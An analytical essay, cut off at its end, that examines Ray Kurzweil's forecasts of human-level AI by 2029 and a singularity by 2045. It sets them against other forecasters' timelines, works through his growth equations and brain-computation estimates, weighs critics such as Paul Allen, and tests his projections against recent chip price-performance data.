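# Kurzweil's Dates for Human-Level AI and the Forecast That It Is a Decade Away

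## Who expects what, and when

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, has forecast since 1999 that computers will match human intelligence by 2029. Since 2005 he has also forecast a "singularity" around 2045, when machine intelligence will vastly exceed our own and merge with it. He gets both dates by extrapolating the growth of computing power. As of December 2026, the first date is about three years away, and several heads of AI laboratories give earlier dates. Other forecasters expect AI that can transform the economy to arrive in about ten years, and some think it will take twenty or more.

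### Kurzweil and his two dates

Kurzweil was building machines that read text and recognise speech long before he was known for his forecasts. He studied computer science and literature at MIT and went on to develop music synthesizers and a product that recognised print in any typeface and read it aloud (MIT SHASS, *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, 2025). BBC Science Focus, in *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, credits him with the first large-vocabulary speech recognition software on the market. He received the US National Medal of Technology in 1999 and entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2002. More recently he worked on language technology at Google, and by October 2025 he was chief AI officer of Beyond Imagination, a robotics firm he co-founded. He also advises Subsense, a company that works on brain-computer interfaces (Fortune, *Will AI ever attain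 consciousness?*, 2026), so he has a professional interest in the merger of brains and computers that he predicts.

Kurzweil set out his forecasts in several books, beginning with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999. He followed it with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in 2024, but he restated the 2029 date most explicitly in an email. In June 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who predicts that AGI (artificial general intelligence) will not arrive by 2029, took an interview with Kurzweil to mean that he had moved his date back to perhaps 2032. Kurzweil wrote to correct him on 22 June, and Marcus (2024) published the reply. Kurzweil said that he still expected AGI by 2029 and still defined it as AI that can perform "any cognitive task an educated human can". His remark in the interview was about the best human poets, whom a "mere" AGI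 might take longer to equal.

Kurzweil repeated his 2029 date on the *Moonshots* podcast in January 2026, according to TeamDay's summary, *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*. He thought 2026 would bring systems that remind people of AGI without convincing them. More convincing systems might come in 2027 or 2028, and he expected everyone to accept by 2029 that AGI was here. An older Fortune profile gives 2027 as his year for computers surpassing human intelligence, but Kurzweil has kept to 2029.

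Kurzweil has been less consistent about what will happen in that year. In *Ray Kurzweil*, an interview for the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described 2029 as the year computers pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and cannot tell machine from person. Ira Flatow, the host of Science Friday, put the forecast to him in the same terms. In remarks to *The Guardian* that ZME Science quoted, he described AGI as AI that can do everything any human can, "but to a superior level". By January 2026, in TeamDay's summary, the definition required expertise across thousands of fields. A chatbot could pass for a person in conversation years before any machine was expert in thousands of fields, so anyone who wants to judge the forecast in 2029 will have to pick one of the versions.

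The later date, for the singularity, has a similar problem. In his MIT lecture of October 2025, Kurzweil said that molecule-sized robots would connect human brains to the cloud during the 2030s, and that by 2045, with the merger complete, human intelligence would expand "a millionfold". Three months later, on *Moonshots*, he said people would reach the singularity within ten years, and he now defined it as being at least a thousand times more intelligent. A thousandfold increase by about 2036 and a millionfold increase by 2045 could lie on one exponential curve, but they can't both be the singularity unless the word covers a period of years.

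### The milestones, and how they move the date

Forecasters attach their dates to different events. *AGI*, as Kurzweil put it to Marcus, is AI that can do any cognitive task an educated human can, though others define it differently. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Full automation* is the point at which machines can do every job, including plumbing and nursing, better and more cheaply than people. *Superintelligence* is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

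Forecasts by Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, show how the choice of milestone can change which camp a forecaster appears to belong to. In January 2026 he said that work would become optional in ten to twenty years, or between 2036 and 2046 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*). In July he told *The Economist* that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humanity in about five years, or around 2031 (Népszava, 2026, *Elon Musk*). The two forecasts are consistent because he evidently expects years to pass between AI reaching that level and the economy no longer needing human labour.

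The word "singularity" causes the most confusion. Musk also said in January that we had entered it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun this year, and the founders of the payments company Stripe dated it to 1 January in a letter to investors. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects these statements and traces the word to a 1993 essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who used it to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence that drives progress ever faster. Clark took from Vinge the idea of scientific progress that people struggle to keep up with, while Kurzweil added the merger with machines. Because they define the word differently, Clark can date the singularity to 2026 and Kurzweil to 2045 without disagreeing about any fact.

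Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described the singularity both as under way and as imminent. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said in July, in an interview that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. On a podcast released on 6 December, he said humanity was "on the eve of" it. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, pointed out that the singularity has no agreed, measurable threshold and no set date. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, would want to see AI set its own goals and sustain itself before he used the term.

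Forecasters also differ in how confident they are in their dates. A *median forecast* is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. It doesn't show how widely the forecaster's estimates spread around that year, and the spread can be very wide. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, yet he gives roughly a 20% chance that AI will outdo every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. Kurzweil, by contrast, offers 2029 as the year by which the matter will be settled, so his median, if he has one, is presumably earlier.

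### Fixed dates and moving distances

A forecaster can name a year, which stays fixed, or a number of years from now, which implies a later date each time the forecast is repeated. Kurzweil's date, 2029, was thirty years away in 1999 and ten in 2019, and is about three years away now. Someone who said "ten years away" in 2016 and says it again in 2026 has moved the predicted date from 2026 to 2036.

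In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) reposted his sceptical 2005 review of Kurzweil's book in October and joked that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. Fusion is the standard example of a technology that is always forecast to be the same number of years away.

Forecast dates can also move earlier. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, followed his estimates through the year. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, give or take one, and in October two to three. The June range ran from mid-2029 to mid-2031, and the October range runs from late 2028 to late 2029. In four months, the far end of his range moved more than a year and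 a half earlier. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, cautions that other outlets quote longer windows from him early in 2026, so the exact path is in dispute, though the direction is not. Hassabis himself said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

### Three views

The *short view* is that transformative AI will arrive within about five years, which in December 2026 means by about 2031. The *decade view* is that it will arrive in roughly seven to fifteen years, between 2033 and 2041. The *long view* is that it will take twenty years or more, which means 2046 at the earliest.

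Few forecasters use the term "transformative AI", so classifying them takes some judgement. Hassabis is easy to classify because he told his Stanford audience in June that AGI would have ten times the impact of the industrial revolution at ten times the speed. For others, the table below uses the date each gives for his own milestone.

Two more people from AI labs hold the short view. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). He means an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically can, a lower bar than Hassabis's. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at Davos in January 2025 that AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" was two to three years away. Kanchwala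 repeats the remark and adds that the definitions differ and that a number isn't right just because people agree on it.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, shares Erdil's decade view. He said on Patel's podcast in October 2025 that AGI was about ten years away. Longer forecasts are more common on large panels than among people who build AI systems. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported when panelists expected AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests).

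| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Stated | View |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Superintelligence | 2027 | November 2026 | Short |
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 (65%, provisional) | November 2026 | Short |
| Dario Amodei | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2027 to early 2028 | January 2025 | Short |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI, with all human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | October 2026 | Short |
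| Ray Kurzweil | AGI | By 2029 | January 2026 | Short |
| Elon Musk | AI exceeding all human intelligence combined | About 2031 | July 2026 | Short |
| Andrej Karpathy | AGI | About 2035 | October 2025 | Decade |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) | November 2026 | Decade |
| John Quiggin | Superhuman AI | "20 years away", half in jest | October 2026 | Long |
| Superforecaster panel | AI ahead of top professionals in non-physical work | 2047 (median) | April–May 2026 | Long |
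| Expert panel | The same | 2050 (median) | April–May 2026 | Long |

Kurzweil has kept his date of 2029, but its classification has changed as it has drawn nearer. By the same bands, it was in the long view until 2009 and the decade view between 2014 and 2022, and it has been in the short view since 2024. He told BBC Science Focus that people found the date alarming when he first gave it. By his account, Stanford University held a conference of a thousand people to discuss it, and they agreed that machines would reach human-level intelligence but thought it would take a hundred years. He has some reason to remember the opposition as large, but his view was an outlier when *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005, and reviewers such as Quiggin treated it as one.

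Kurzweil now calls 2029 conservative. Legg's and Amodei's dates are earlier, and Hassabis's range ends at Kurzweil's deadline. Some of the gap arises because a deadline will always look later than a median from someone with the same beliefs. But the people in the public debate have also changed, and Kurzweil, who once seemed reckless by comparison, now seems patient.

The same thing has happened to the forecast that AGI is about ten years away. In 1999, a forecast of 2036 would have been seven years later than Kurzweil's and more than sixty years earlier than the Stanford audience's. In December 2026, it is later than every laboratory head's date in the table and more than ten years earlier than either panel's median.

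## How Kurzweil arrives at 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil starts both forecasts from a general claim about technology that he calls the law of accelerating returns. He reaches 2029 by adding an estimate of how much computing a human brain does and a judgement about how long the software will take. He reaches 2045 by also setting a threshold for how far machines must surpass people before he will call it a singularity. Critics have mostly challenged the law, but the dates depend at least as much on these additions.

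### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that technological progress speeds up because people use the best tools of one generation to make the next, as engineers use computers to design better computers. People also spend more on developing a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which speeds it up further. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limits, and engineers switch to another. Growth within each method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat. He holds that the S-curves join into one continuing exponential, meaning growth by the same factor in each equal period.

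Kurzweil's main evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, which shows how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only integrated circuits. Kurzweil calculates that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

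Kurzweil also applies the law to progress as a whole. He thinks the rate at which new paradigms replace old ones doubles every decade. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimates on that basis that the whole twentieth century achieved about 20 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and that the twenty-first will achieve about 20,000. The second figure follows from counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, which gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and a total of 20,460 after ten. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is nearer 15,000. A larger problem is that there is no agreed unit of technical progress, so nobody can check the doubling.

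The graph of computers is better supported, but exponential growth usually ends. Kurzweil himself gives the standard example of rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. He replies that technological growth depends on two resources that won't run short this century: the tools each generation passes to the next, and the variety of human ingenuity and market conditions. When progress under one paradigm has leveled off, another has replaced it, and he counts at least four such replacements in computing.

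Four replacements are a small number to generalise from, and one that came ten years late would leave the curve flat for ten years. Kurzweil (2006) was more careful in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, a reply to the technology writer Kevin Kelly. He wrote that anyone who extends the line has to make sure that paradigms to support it are available and will not saturate. The law therefore depends on an engineering survey of what might come next. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a retrospective on his forecasts, states more bluntly that few trends keep up the same intensity for twenty years.

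Other critics object to his choice of examples. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* charged him with picking technologies that fit his argument. Readers who commented on it listed some that don't, including nuclear power, drug discovery, construction costs and transport, where the speed record for a crewed aircraft dates from 1976. Processor clock speed was also on the list, but one commenter defended Kurzweil on that point because chips with slower clocks were doing more work and he tracks computing power per dollar. On solar power, one commenter complained that he plotted total installed capacity, which was growing exponentially, when he should have plotted the power a dollar buys. By another commenter's figures, that had been doubling only about once a decade.

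The criticism that Kurzweil selected his evidence is valid for the law of accelerating returns as he stated it in 2001, when he said it applied to all of technology. It weakens his dates for AI less, because they only require computing to keep getting cheaper. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil gave a narrower version of the law, in which "information technologies like computing" get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design.

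His graph of landmark events in evolution and technology raises a similar problem. Anyone drawing up such a list will include fewer events from further back, because people know recent inventions in more detail than old ones. The blogger Kevin Drum extended the line on this graph, which has logarithmic scales on both axes, and Kelly cited the result against Kurzweil. Kurzweil replied that extending a line on such a graph is invalid, and that he meant the graph only to show that the pace had quickened. If so, the landmarks can't be used to forecast dates, and his dates have to come from the price of computing.

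### The equations

Kurzweil gives the mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, in calculations per second (cps). W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = c₁W

He also assumes that people add to this knowledge at a rate proportional to their computing power:

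dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

and V grows in the same way, with a constant doubling time.

But the doubling times in his data get shorter. To account for this, Kurzweil brings in N, the resources that people devote to computation, and assumes that they grow exponentially as well: N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to the power of each machine multiplied by the resources:

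dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The growth rate of W is no longer constant, because it contains an exponential of its own. Starting from W₀ at time zero, the solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

This is a double exponential: the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.

For the twentieth-century machines, Kurzweil fits the curve

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

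The formula gives a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second for 1900, about 2.5 billion for 2000 and 10¹⁶ for 2023. The doubling time shrinks from about four years in 1900 to just over fourteen months in 2000 and about eight months in 2045.

Kurzweil's simple model assumes that knowledge grows at a rate strictly proportional to its current level, and much depends on that assumption. In the more general equation dW/dt = kWᵃ, where W is knowledge, his model sets a at exactly 1. If a is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil works through that case but sets it aside because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. If a is below 1, each advance makes the next one harder, and growth is slower than exponential. At a = ½, for example, knowledge eventually grows only with the square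 of time. Kurzweil calls his model conservative because innovations in computing tend to multiply one another's effects and he only adds them. He doesn't work through the case where a is below 1, which is close to what his best-known critic had in mind.

### How fast a brain computes

To compare computers with people, Kurzweil needs a figure for the brain in the same unit. At the turn of the century he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each, and by 200 calculations per second in each connection:

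10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ cps

Kurzweil calculated from his curve that $1,000 would buy this much computing around 2023, though elsewhere in the same essay he gave "around 2020" for personal computers. From 2000 onwards, his projection switches to counting the simple calculations of a neural network (a program of connected units loosely modelled on neurons), which he took to be at least a hundred times cheaper than those of a conventional processor. He estimated that this switch moved the date about six years earlier.

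By 2005 Kurzweil had two estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain. Reproducing what each region does would take about 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps). Simulating the important details of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹ cps, based on 10¹¹ neurons, 10³ connections per neuron, 10² transactions per second at each connection and 10³ calculations per transaction. He used the lower estimate for his dates. In 2006 he told Kelly that four ways of estimating it had given answers between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ cps, and that 10¹⁶ was therefore the cautious choice. In his 2024 book he uses 10¹⁴ cps.

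The deep-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) thought Kurzweil's 2005 estimate of the brain's computing power was far too low. He argued that knowledge in neuroscience doubles about every year, so the field knew roughly a thousandth as much in 2005 as it did ten years later. He admitted that the doubling had been slower at first, but still put the share well below 1%. Discoveries since 2005 included evidence that the connections between neurons process information as well as carry it. Dettmers believed that such findings raised the estimate of the brain's computing power by many orders of magnitude. He also complained that Kurzweil had never updated his figure, which Kurzweil has since lowered.

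Kurzweil pointed out in 2001 that even a large error in estimating the brain's speed would change his forecast by only a few years. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so if computing per dollar doubles every year, hardware to match a brain a thousand times faster than estimated would arrive ten years later. That delay is minor in a forecast for the century, but it is enough to move a date of 2029 to the late 2030s.

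### Software, and the step to 2029

In his 2008 Scientific American article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine*, Kurzweil called processing power necessary but not sufficient and said that software mattered more. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's speed by around 2020. By 2029, he expected people to have largely mastered the software of intelligence and an average personal computer to equal a thousand brains. That thousandfold increase is ten more doublings, but the nine years he allowed for software don't come from the trend in computing prices. In Edge's *THE SINGULARITY*, he acknowledged that many observers accepted his view of the hardware and that the software was more controversial.

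Kurzweil expected the software for human-level AI to come mainly from copying the brain. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, reconstructs his argument step by step. He argues that the resolution of brain scanners doubles every year, that databases of brain scans and models double in size about as fast, and that researchers quickly turn new data into working models. He concludes that understanding of the brain also grows exponentially, and that by the end of the 2020s it will be good enough for computers to pass the Turing test.

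Kurzweil described several ways to scan the brain. Researchers could freeze a brain, slice it thinly and record every neuron and connection, or improve scanners that work from outside the skull. In 2001 he thought the most practical way to capture all the important detail was to send billions of blood-cell-sized robots through the brain's capillaries, and he expected this to be viable by 2030. That would be a year too late for the 2029 date, but he also argued that researchers would not need to see every connection because each region is so repetitive. His favourite precedent was the human genome. At the speeds possible when the project began, sequencing it would have taken thousands of years, yet the project finished on time.

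Kurzweil also thought the brain was manageable because the genome contains its design. He calculated that the genome holds only 30 to 100 million bytes of information once repetition is removed, so the design must be about a billion times simpler than the finished brain. A reader who commented on *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* broadly accepted this but pointed out that a short program may be very hard to write and need a great deal of computing to run, and that a copied brain would also need a human-like environment to learn from.

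AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil argues software will develop fast without measuring its progress in years or comparing it with that of hardware. His reasons might make the 2020s a plausible date for the software, but they would also make the 2030s plausible.

AI developers took a different route. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, strengthening the connections that lead to right answers and weakening the others. Kurzweil recalls that in 1964 Frank Rosenblatt showed him the Perceptron, a single-layer network that recognised printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt told him that more layers would fix this. Five years later Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single-layer network couldn't tell whether a shape was all in one piece, and the field lost most of its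 funding. By Kurzweil's figures, the price-performance of computing then improved about 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016, which made networks with many layers affordable.

Deep learning took the general idea of connected units from the brain, but its developers did not need to scan one. In 2006 Kurzweil had expected researchers to work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years. That period ended in 2026, and the leading AI systems don't depend on such an understanding of the brain. In his 2001 essay he listed training neural networks as one possible route. He also predicted that computers would be able to read by the 2010s and could then take in all the world's literature, much as language models are trained today. But he called copying the brain "the most compelling scenario". By 2006 he admitted that it had not so far been a major source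 of AI methods, and described it as an existence proof that the software was obtainable.

Kurzweil was right that cheap computing would bring the software within reach, but largely wrong about how. He expected the yearly doubling in brain scanning to deliver the software in the 2020s. Because progress came by a different route, his original argument no longer supports his timetable, even if AGI does arrive by 2029.

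### Paul Allen's complexity brake

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in a *Technology Review* article, "The Singularity Isn't Near", that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* describes three ways the argument says developers could get the software for it: understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought each was unlikely to succeed by then. In his view, brain science advances irregularly, through occasional discoveries such as the brain's ability to rewire itself, and shows no sign of exponential acceleration. Even a perfect scan of a brain would be useless without knowledge of how the parts behave. AI research seemed to him far from its goal and not speeding up.

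This rested on what Allen and Greaves called the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes the claim that understanding the brain is "getting harder as we learn more". Each answer uncovers more structure to explain.

Kurzweil wrote in his appendix that similar formulas hold for knowledge of human intelligence, so Allen's brake, the claim that progress gets harder as we learn more, can be added to his equations as an exponent a below 1. On its own, that exponent ends exponential growth. But Kurzweil also assumes that resources grow exponentially, and knowledge then settles into growing at the rate c₄/(1 − a), an ordinary exponential with a constant doubling time. Doubling times would no longer shorten, but growth would fall below exponential only if resources stopped growing exponentially. Allen could still be right about 2045, since a steady exponential may be too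 slow, but the brake alone doesn't establish that. AI Impacts reached a similar verdict by a different route. We can't tell whether a field will arrive by a given date just from knowing that progress is slow and the distance long, and Allen offered no measurements.

The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, applied the same idea to machines that design their successors. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new one only about 70% as intelligent as itself (the square root of 2 is about 1.41, which is about 70% of 2), and the improvement would stall. This result depends on the exponent, which Naam chose for the sake of argument, much as Kurzweil assumed his.

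Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he was parodying, since he cited only the 2001 essay and did not address the book's arguments. The complaint had some justification, because Kurzweil had answered the complexity brake years before with his calculation about the genome. If most of the brain's complexity is repetition of a compact design, researchers who keep finding more detail are not necessarily finding more design. Kurzweil also blamed "scientist's pessimism", meaning that specialists absorbed in today's difficulties underrate what later tools will do. Such pessimism may explain an expert's mistake, but it isn't evidence that the expert has made one.

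The writer Lincoln Cannon gave a different reply in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011). He denied that anyone had to understand the brain first, because scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. Allen's answer to scanning was that people can't simulate a system without knowing what its parts do. He had much less of an answer for learning systems. He gave the least detail about his third route, building an equivalent from scratch, which is the one developers took. They have made a lot of progress without understanding the brain or, in much detail, their own networks. Kurzweil's date no longer depends on neuroscience, though the complexity brake may well operate there.

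### The 2045 calculation

For the singularity, Kurzweil compares the computing power that the world produces in a year with that of all human brains together. AI Impacts gives the steps from the 2005 book. Ten billion people at 10¹⁶ cps each make 10²⁶ cps. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ cps, and the world will be spending about $10¹² (a trillion dollars) a year on computation. That sum buys a billion lots of $1,000, so

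10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ cps

In other words, each year's new machines will match the whole human race. Kurzweil doesn't call this the singularity, because it is not yet a profound enough expansion of intelligence. He waits until the mid-2040s, when he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ cps by itself. With the same spending,

10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ cps

which is a billion times the capacity of all human brains. On that basis he sets the date at 2045.

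The multiplication is right, but the timing doesn't follow from yearly doubling. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings, so yearly doubling from 2031 would reach 10²⁶ in about 2061. To get there by 2045, computing per dollar would have to double about every five and a half months. The same mismatch appears in an interview with ACM Ubiquity, where Kurzweil said that machine intelligence would double in power every year once it reached human levels, and that it would be thousands of times more powerful than human intelligence by the 2030s and billions of times by the 2040s. Going from thousands to billions takes twenty doublings, which fits yearly doubling only if measured from the start of the 2030s to the end of the 2040s.

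A higher starting point closes some of the gap. Kurzweil allowed that specialised chips and idle machines on the internet might raise the early-2030s figure to 10²⁰ cps per $1,000, and yearly doubling from there would reach the 2045 figure in about 2051. His double exponential narrows the gap further, since its doubling times keep shrinking, but even his fitted curve is late. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* has $1,000 buying the capacity of the human race around 2049, and the formula gives only about a fortieth of that for 2045. In a 2008 Scientific American article, he put the same event in 2055, give or take a year or two.

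By 2024 Kurzweil was giving the doubling time as about sixteen months. The table shows what each pace implies if spending stays at a trillion dollars a year. In every row except the one for Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ cps in 2031.

| Pace of computing per dollar | Year of the billionfold mark | Machines built in 2045, compared with all human brains |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 5.6 months | 2045 | 1 billion times |
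| Kurzweil's fitted curve | About 2049 | 24 million times |
| Doubling every year | About 2061 | 16,000 times |
| Doubling every 16 months | About 2071 | 1,400 times |

Faster growth in spending would bring the dates forward only slightly, because ten times the money saves a little over three doublings. Kurzweil could also appeal to machines that improve themselves. In *So what is the singularity?*, a question-and-answer page on his website, he says that non-biological intelligence will have access to its own design and will improve it in ever faster cycles. But the law of accelerating returns already includes the help that computers give in designing their successors, so self-improvement would have to be an additional effect, and the 2045 calculation contains no figure for it.

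The last column of the table matters more than the dates, because even the slowest pace gives the machines built in 2045 more than a thousand times humanity's raw computing power. Whether that falls short depends on why the threshold is a billion, and AI Impacts could find no reason for it. The group said a billion might serve as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should surely have happened, but it was unclear why matching all of humanity in the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. It also noted that machines can have some advantages over people, such as accuracy, without being better overall.

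Kurzweil comes closest to answering this in his reply to Kelly, who had objected that an exponential curve looks the same at every point. Kurzweil agreed, but said that the consequences of the growth differ along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 80 million, on the same curve ten years later, changed the world. This is a good reason to expect a threshold, but it doesn't help locate one. At one doubling a year, raising or lowering the threshold by a factor of a thousand moves the singularity by ten years.

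AI Impacts also objects that Kurzweil counts the machines produced in one year, when he ought to count all the machines in use. If output doubles every year and nobody ever throws a computer away, the total in use is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … times the latest year's output, which is never more than twice that output. The correction would therefore make the date at most a year earlier.

In 2005 Kurzweil based the 2045 date on a calculation of the world's yearly output of computing power. By 2024 he was using the same year for a different prediction, that merging with machines will increase people's own intelligence a millionfold. The 2005 calculation didn't cover how quickly engineers can connect a brain to a computer.

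## What the hardware record shows

Kurzweil's dates depend on how much computing a fixed sum of money buys, so chip prices are a direct test of them. Chips have kept getting cheaper, but more slowly than he projected. AI developers more than made up the difference by spending more and using better software. Later forecasters kept his idea of comparing machines with the brain, but added budgets and software to the calculation.

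### What $1,000 buys

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil forecast that about $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain by 2019. At the time, he estimated that power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

Checking this requires deciding what counts as a calculation. Chip makers quote speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is, for example, multiplying two numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts operations on 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven significant digits, so that old and new chips are comparable. Newer chips are often much faster with shorter, less precise numbers, such as 16-bit ones, and neural networks tolerate the rounding. Kurzweil's projections counted the simple calculations of neural networks, so 16-bit arithmetic seems a fair basis for the check.

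Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reported that Nvidia's V100, a leading AI chip in 2019, ran at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (for 16-bit arithmetic) and cost about $10,000. At that price, $1,000 bought about 10¹³ FLOP/s, one two-thousandth of what Kurzweil had forecast. Gaming cards cost less per operation, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

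For recent years there is a better measure. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, by a research institute that tracks trends in AI, covers 24 AI chips and weights each by how much buyers spent on it. It multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in its numbers, which puts all formats on one scale. At the end of 2025 the average dollar bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. For $1,000 and 16-bit numbers, that gives

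1.4 × 10¹² × 1,000 ÷ 16 ≈ 9 × 10¹³ operations per second

Another year at the same trend would bring it to about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ by now. The 1999 figure for the brain is still about 150 times as large. Counting 8-bit operations instead would halve that ratio.

Kurzweil's 2005 curve was more cautious than his 1999 forecast, but chips have fallen behind that too.

| Per $1,000 | 2019 | Start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
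| Kurzweil's fitted curve (cps) | 5.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| AI chips (16-bit operations per second) | 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Shortfall | 55 times | About 1,250 times |
| Year in which the curve passed the measured level | 2013 | 2016 |

Chips were about six years behind Kurzweil's curve in 2019 and about ten years behind at the start of 2026. The gap is widening because he predicted that doubling times would shrink, and they haven't.

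### How fast chips get cheaper

Since 2023, performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years. Kurzweil expected a doubling every year, and the figure he gave in 2024, sixteen months (about 1.3 years), is just below that range.

Three years of data could mislead, because the gains come in spurts. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so data from 2025 alone would seem to support Kurzweil. A longer comparison agrees with the trend. Nvidia's GB300, which buyers began to receive in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as powerful, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. That is a little over five doublings in nine years, or one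 every 1.7 years. Yearly doubling would have made it 512 times as cost-effective.

These figures use the speeds on chip makers' specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach. They also include Nvidia's profit margin. Google's TPU v6e gives about two and a half times the average performance per dollar, partly because Epoch prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Nvidia's pricing may therefore explain some of the lag behind Kurzweil's curve, and competition could reverse that part.

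If the present pace continues, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in about 2044, rather than in the early 2030s as Kurzweil expected, and his threshold for the singularity will move from 2045 to the 2090s.

### Bigger budgets and better software

AI did not slow down to match. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on 5 November, tracks training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly gain from cheaper chips gives 5.2, which accounts for nearly all of the growth in compute.

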